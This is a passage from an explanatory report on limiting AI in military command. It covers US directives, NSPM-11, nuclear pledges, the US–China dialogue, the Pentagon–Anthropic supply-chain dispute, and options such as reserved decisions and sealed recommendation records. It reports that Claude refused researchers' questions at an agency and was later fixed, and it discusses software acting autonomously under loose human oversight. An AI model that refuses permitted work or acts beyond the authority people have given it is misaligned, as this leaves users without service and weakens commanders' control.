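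An army can narrow the accountability gap by treating the delegation itself as an order. The officer who approves each new permission would sign a document stating what the software may order and which tests justify that permission. If he signed without reading the tests, a court martial would have a specific act to judge. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states also pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, even when nobody was at fault. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, favour oversight throughout a system's life and limits built into its design. These measures would also leave a clearer record of who decided what.

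### Do weapons rules reach planning software?

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use.

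The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, such as software that drafts plans, ranks targets or sends fuel convoys. Maven would be a harder case without its approval click, because the software and the missile together might then count as a weapon that selects its own targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

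On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by late November, so the 2023 text probably still applies. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but that does not settle how much authority a commander may give them.

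In April, the Pentagon approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine without announcing it. The revision describes a move from systems in which people start each action to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", as Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported. It also says AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the reply can both be true, since the Pentagon was describing its current systems rather than future ones.

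Congress could write a broader rule. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI, but neither has passed, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal. Lawyers disagree about whether planning software qualifies. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants binding new rules on autonomous weapons. It accepts that decision-support systems can help people follow the law, for example by showing where civilians are, but insists that they support human judgement rather than replace it. That would permit Maven's target list, but not an approval given before anyone had time to consider the decision.

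### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have promised more about nuclear weapons than about any other area of military AI. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement carries no penalty, and a 2023 bill to deny federal money for launches by autonomous systems did not become law. Still, a statute is harder to undo than a presidential policy, because a presidential memorandum cannot repeal an act of Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that one such memorandum, NSPM-11, revoked some of the Biden administration's restrictions on AI.

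On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision, so software could still judge whether an attack was under way and propose the options a president would choose from.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used almost the same words in 1985. The statement expresses a shared aim but puts no limit on software.

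### Summits, resolutions and the US–China dialogue

Since 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea have led a series of summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported the first call to action in The Hague. China did not endorse the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

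In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed, for a resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. A year later the Assembly arranged further discussions for 2026 and passed a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, which most nuclear-armed states did not support. These texts are not legally binding.

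The United States and China announced their own AI dialogue in September 2026, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had begun. He expected the two governments to compare ways of testing advanced models and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

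Bessent was more specific after the Shenzhen meeting, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carried a third wording, that no major operation should begin without a person involved.

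These wordings would have different effects. At the port, the first would forbid software from rerouting a fuel convoy by itself, while the second would allow it, because rerouting a convoy would probably not count as a major action. The third could allow software to run everything once a general had ordered the operation to start. None of them defines "involved", which might mean choosing a target or only watching a screen.

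The agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

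So far, the public results are a planned warning channel and an oral understanding known mainly from a few remarks Bessent made on television. These results are small, but they may make each army slightly less afraid that the other has already automated its command.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Maven already used its model, Claude. In negotiations, the company asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Neither limit covered what Claude did in Maven, such as ranking targets for officers to approve.

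After the talks failed, Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026, the day before the Iran war began, that he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' military work. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude.

The Pentagon said it didn't want to use Claude for either purpose, and objected to needing a company's permission for lawful operations. Its argument is strong in a headquarters, because a joint commander who has planned the minehunters' escort around a model can't have it refuse halfway through because its developer reads the contract differently. The government showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its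 terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government argued that people could die if the model refused during an operation. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over a supplier's terms.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that the Pentagon could buy from someone else but had no right to punish it for refusing a contract term and speaking publicly about AI policy. It also said that the supply chain risk label exists mainly to stop sabotage, and that it had no hostile motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude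 after delivery, and that Anthropic had later fixed Claude's refusals.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company. It found that the first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the majority didn't require a hostile motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, but that this hadn't affected the result. It attributed the order to the disputed contract term, not to Anthropic's public statements.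 The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, writing that companies would avoid building in safeguards if doing so could get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

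In late November, the California court's injunction blocked the label under the first law, but the exclusion under the second remained in force. NSPM-11 has made the Pentagon's position general policy. It directs agencies to use contract terms that stop any company from disabling or altering an AI system the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

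Limits that a supplier sets on the use of its software are a weak safeguard for command, whoever wins in court, because the Pentagon has already found other suppliers and a company can later change its terms. But a promise to use software lawfully protects people only where the law applies, and very little law covers software that plans and recommends. The Pentagon claims that public officials should set the limits, but its claim is less persuasive because those officials have set so few.

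### Which limits could work?

Armies and governments have several practical options for limiting AI in command. Whether a rival can verify a limit matters most when an army will accept that limit only if the rival does too.

| Limit | What it would prevent | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved to people | the gravest actions without a person's order | hardly, because permissions are secret and easy to change |
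| Caps on tempo | approvals too hurried to catch errors | partly, by counting strikes |
| Records of each recommendation | later denial of what the software proposed | partly, if the army seals them |
| Testing before delegation | authority for software with faults that tests can find | only what the army chooses to show |
| Hotlines | mistaking an accident for an attack | yes, by using them |

A list of reserved decisions works best when it names specific actions. A phrase like "major military actions" would leave a duty officer unsure what it covered. At the port, the list might include firing across the ceasefire line, attacking a missile-warning radar and changing the list itself. A longer list prevents more accidents but slows the response. Requiring an officer's approval to switch on a missile-guidance radar would have reduced the alarm when the robot boat drifted across the line, but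 it might have let a real attack get closer.

A cap on the tempo of strikes should depend on the number of reviewers, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. If an army promises at least 30 minutes of review per target, an enemy that counts 2,000 strikes in a day can't tell whether the army has broken its promise or added reviewers. A cap hurts an army most when it is losing, so a promise to keep one would be least reliable then.

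Records would do most to close the responsibility gap, because they show what the software proposed, what evidence it displayed and how long the officer spent reviewing it. An army could let outsiders partly verify these records without revealing its plans. Each night a program would compute a short code from each entry, and the army would give the codes to a neutral body. If anyone later edited an entry, it would no longer match its code. After a disputed strike, the army could open the relevant entry to an agreed investigator, who would check it against the code. This wouldn't reveal orders given outside the system.

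Testing is in an army's own interest, so it needs no treaty. The Pentagon aims to deliver new models within 30 days of their release, and a result for the old model may not hold for the new one, so tests would have to be fast and repeatable. An army is unlikely to show a rival its software's failure rates, because they would reveal where to attack. It could more safely demonstrate that the software stops when a person orders it to.

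Hotlines have the longest record. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their operators send regular test messages. But a working line doesn't guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Software could also act too quickly for a call to help. In the exchange at the port, the defenders fired all their missiles within two minutes, before a duty officer had reached his own colonel. A hotline for automated forces would need a rule on each side requiring the software to hold fire long enough for someone to pick up the telephone.
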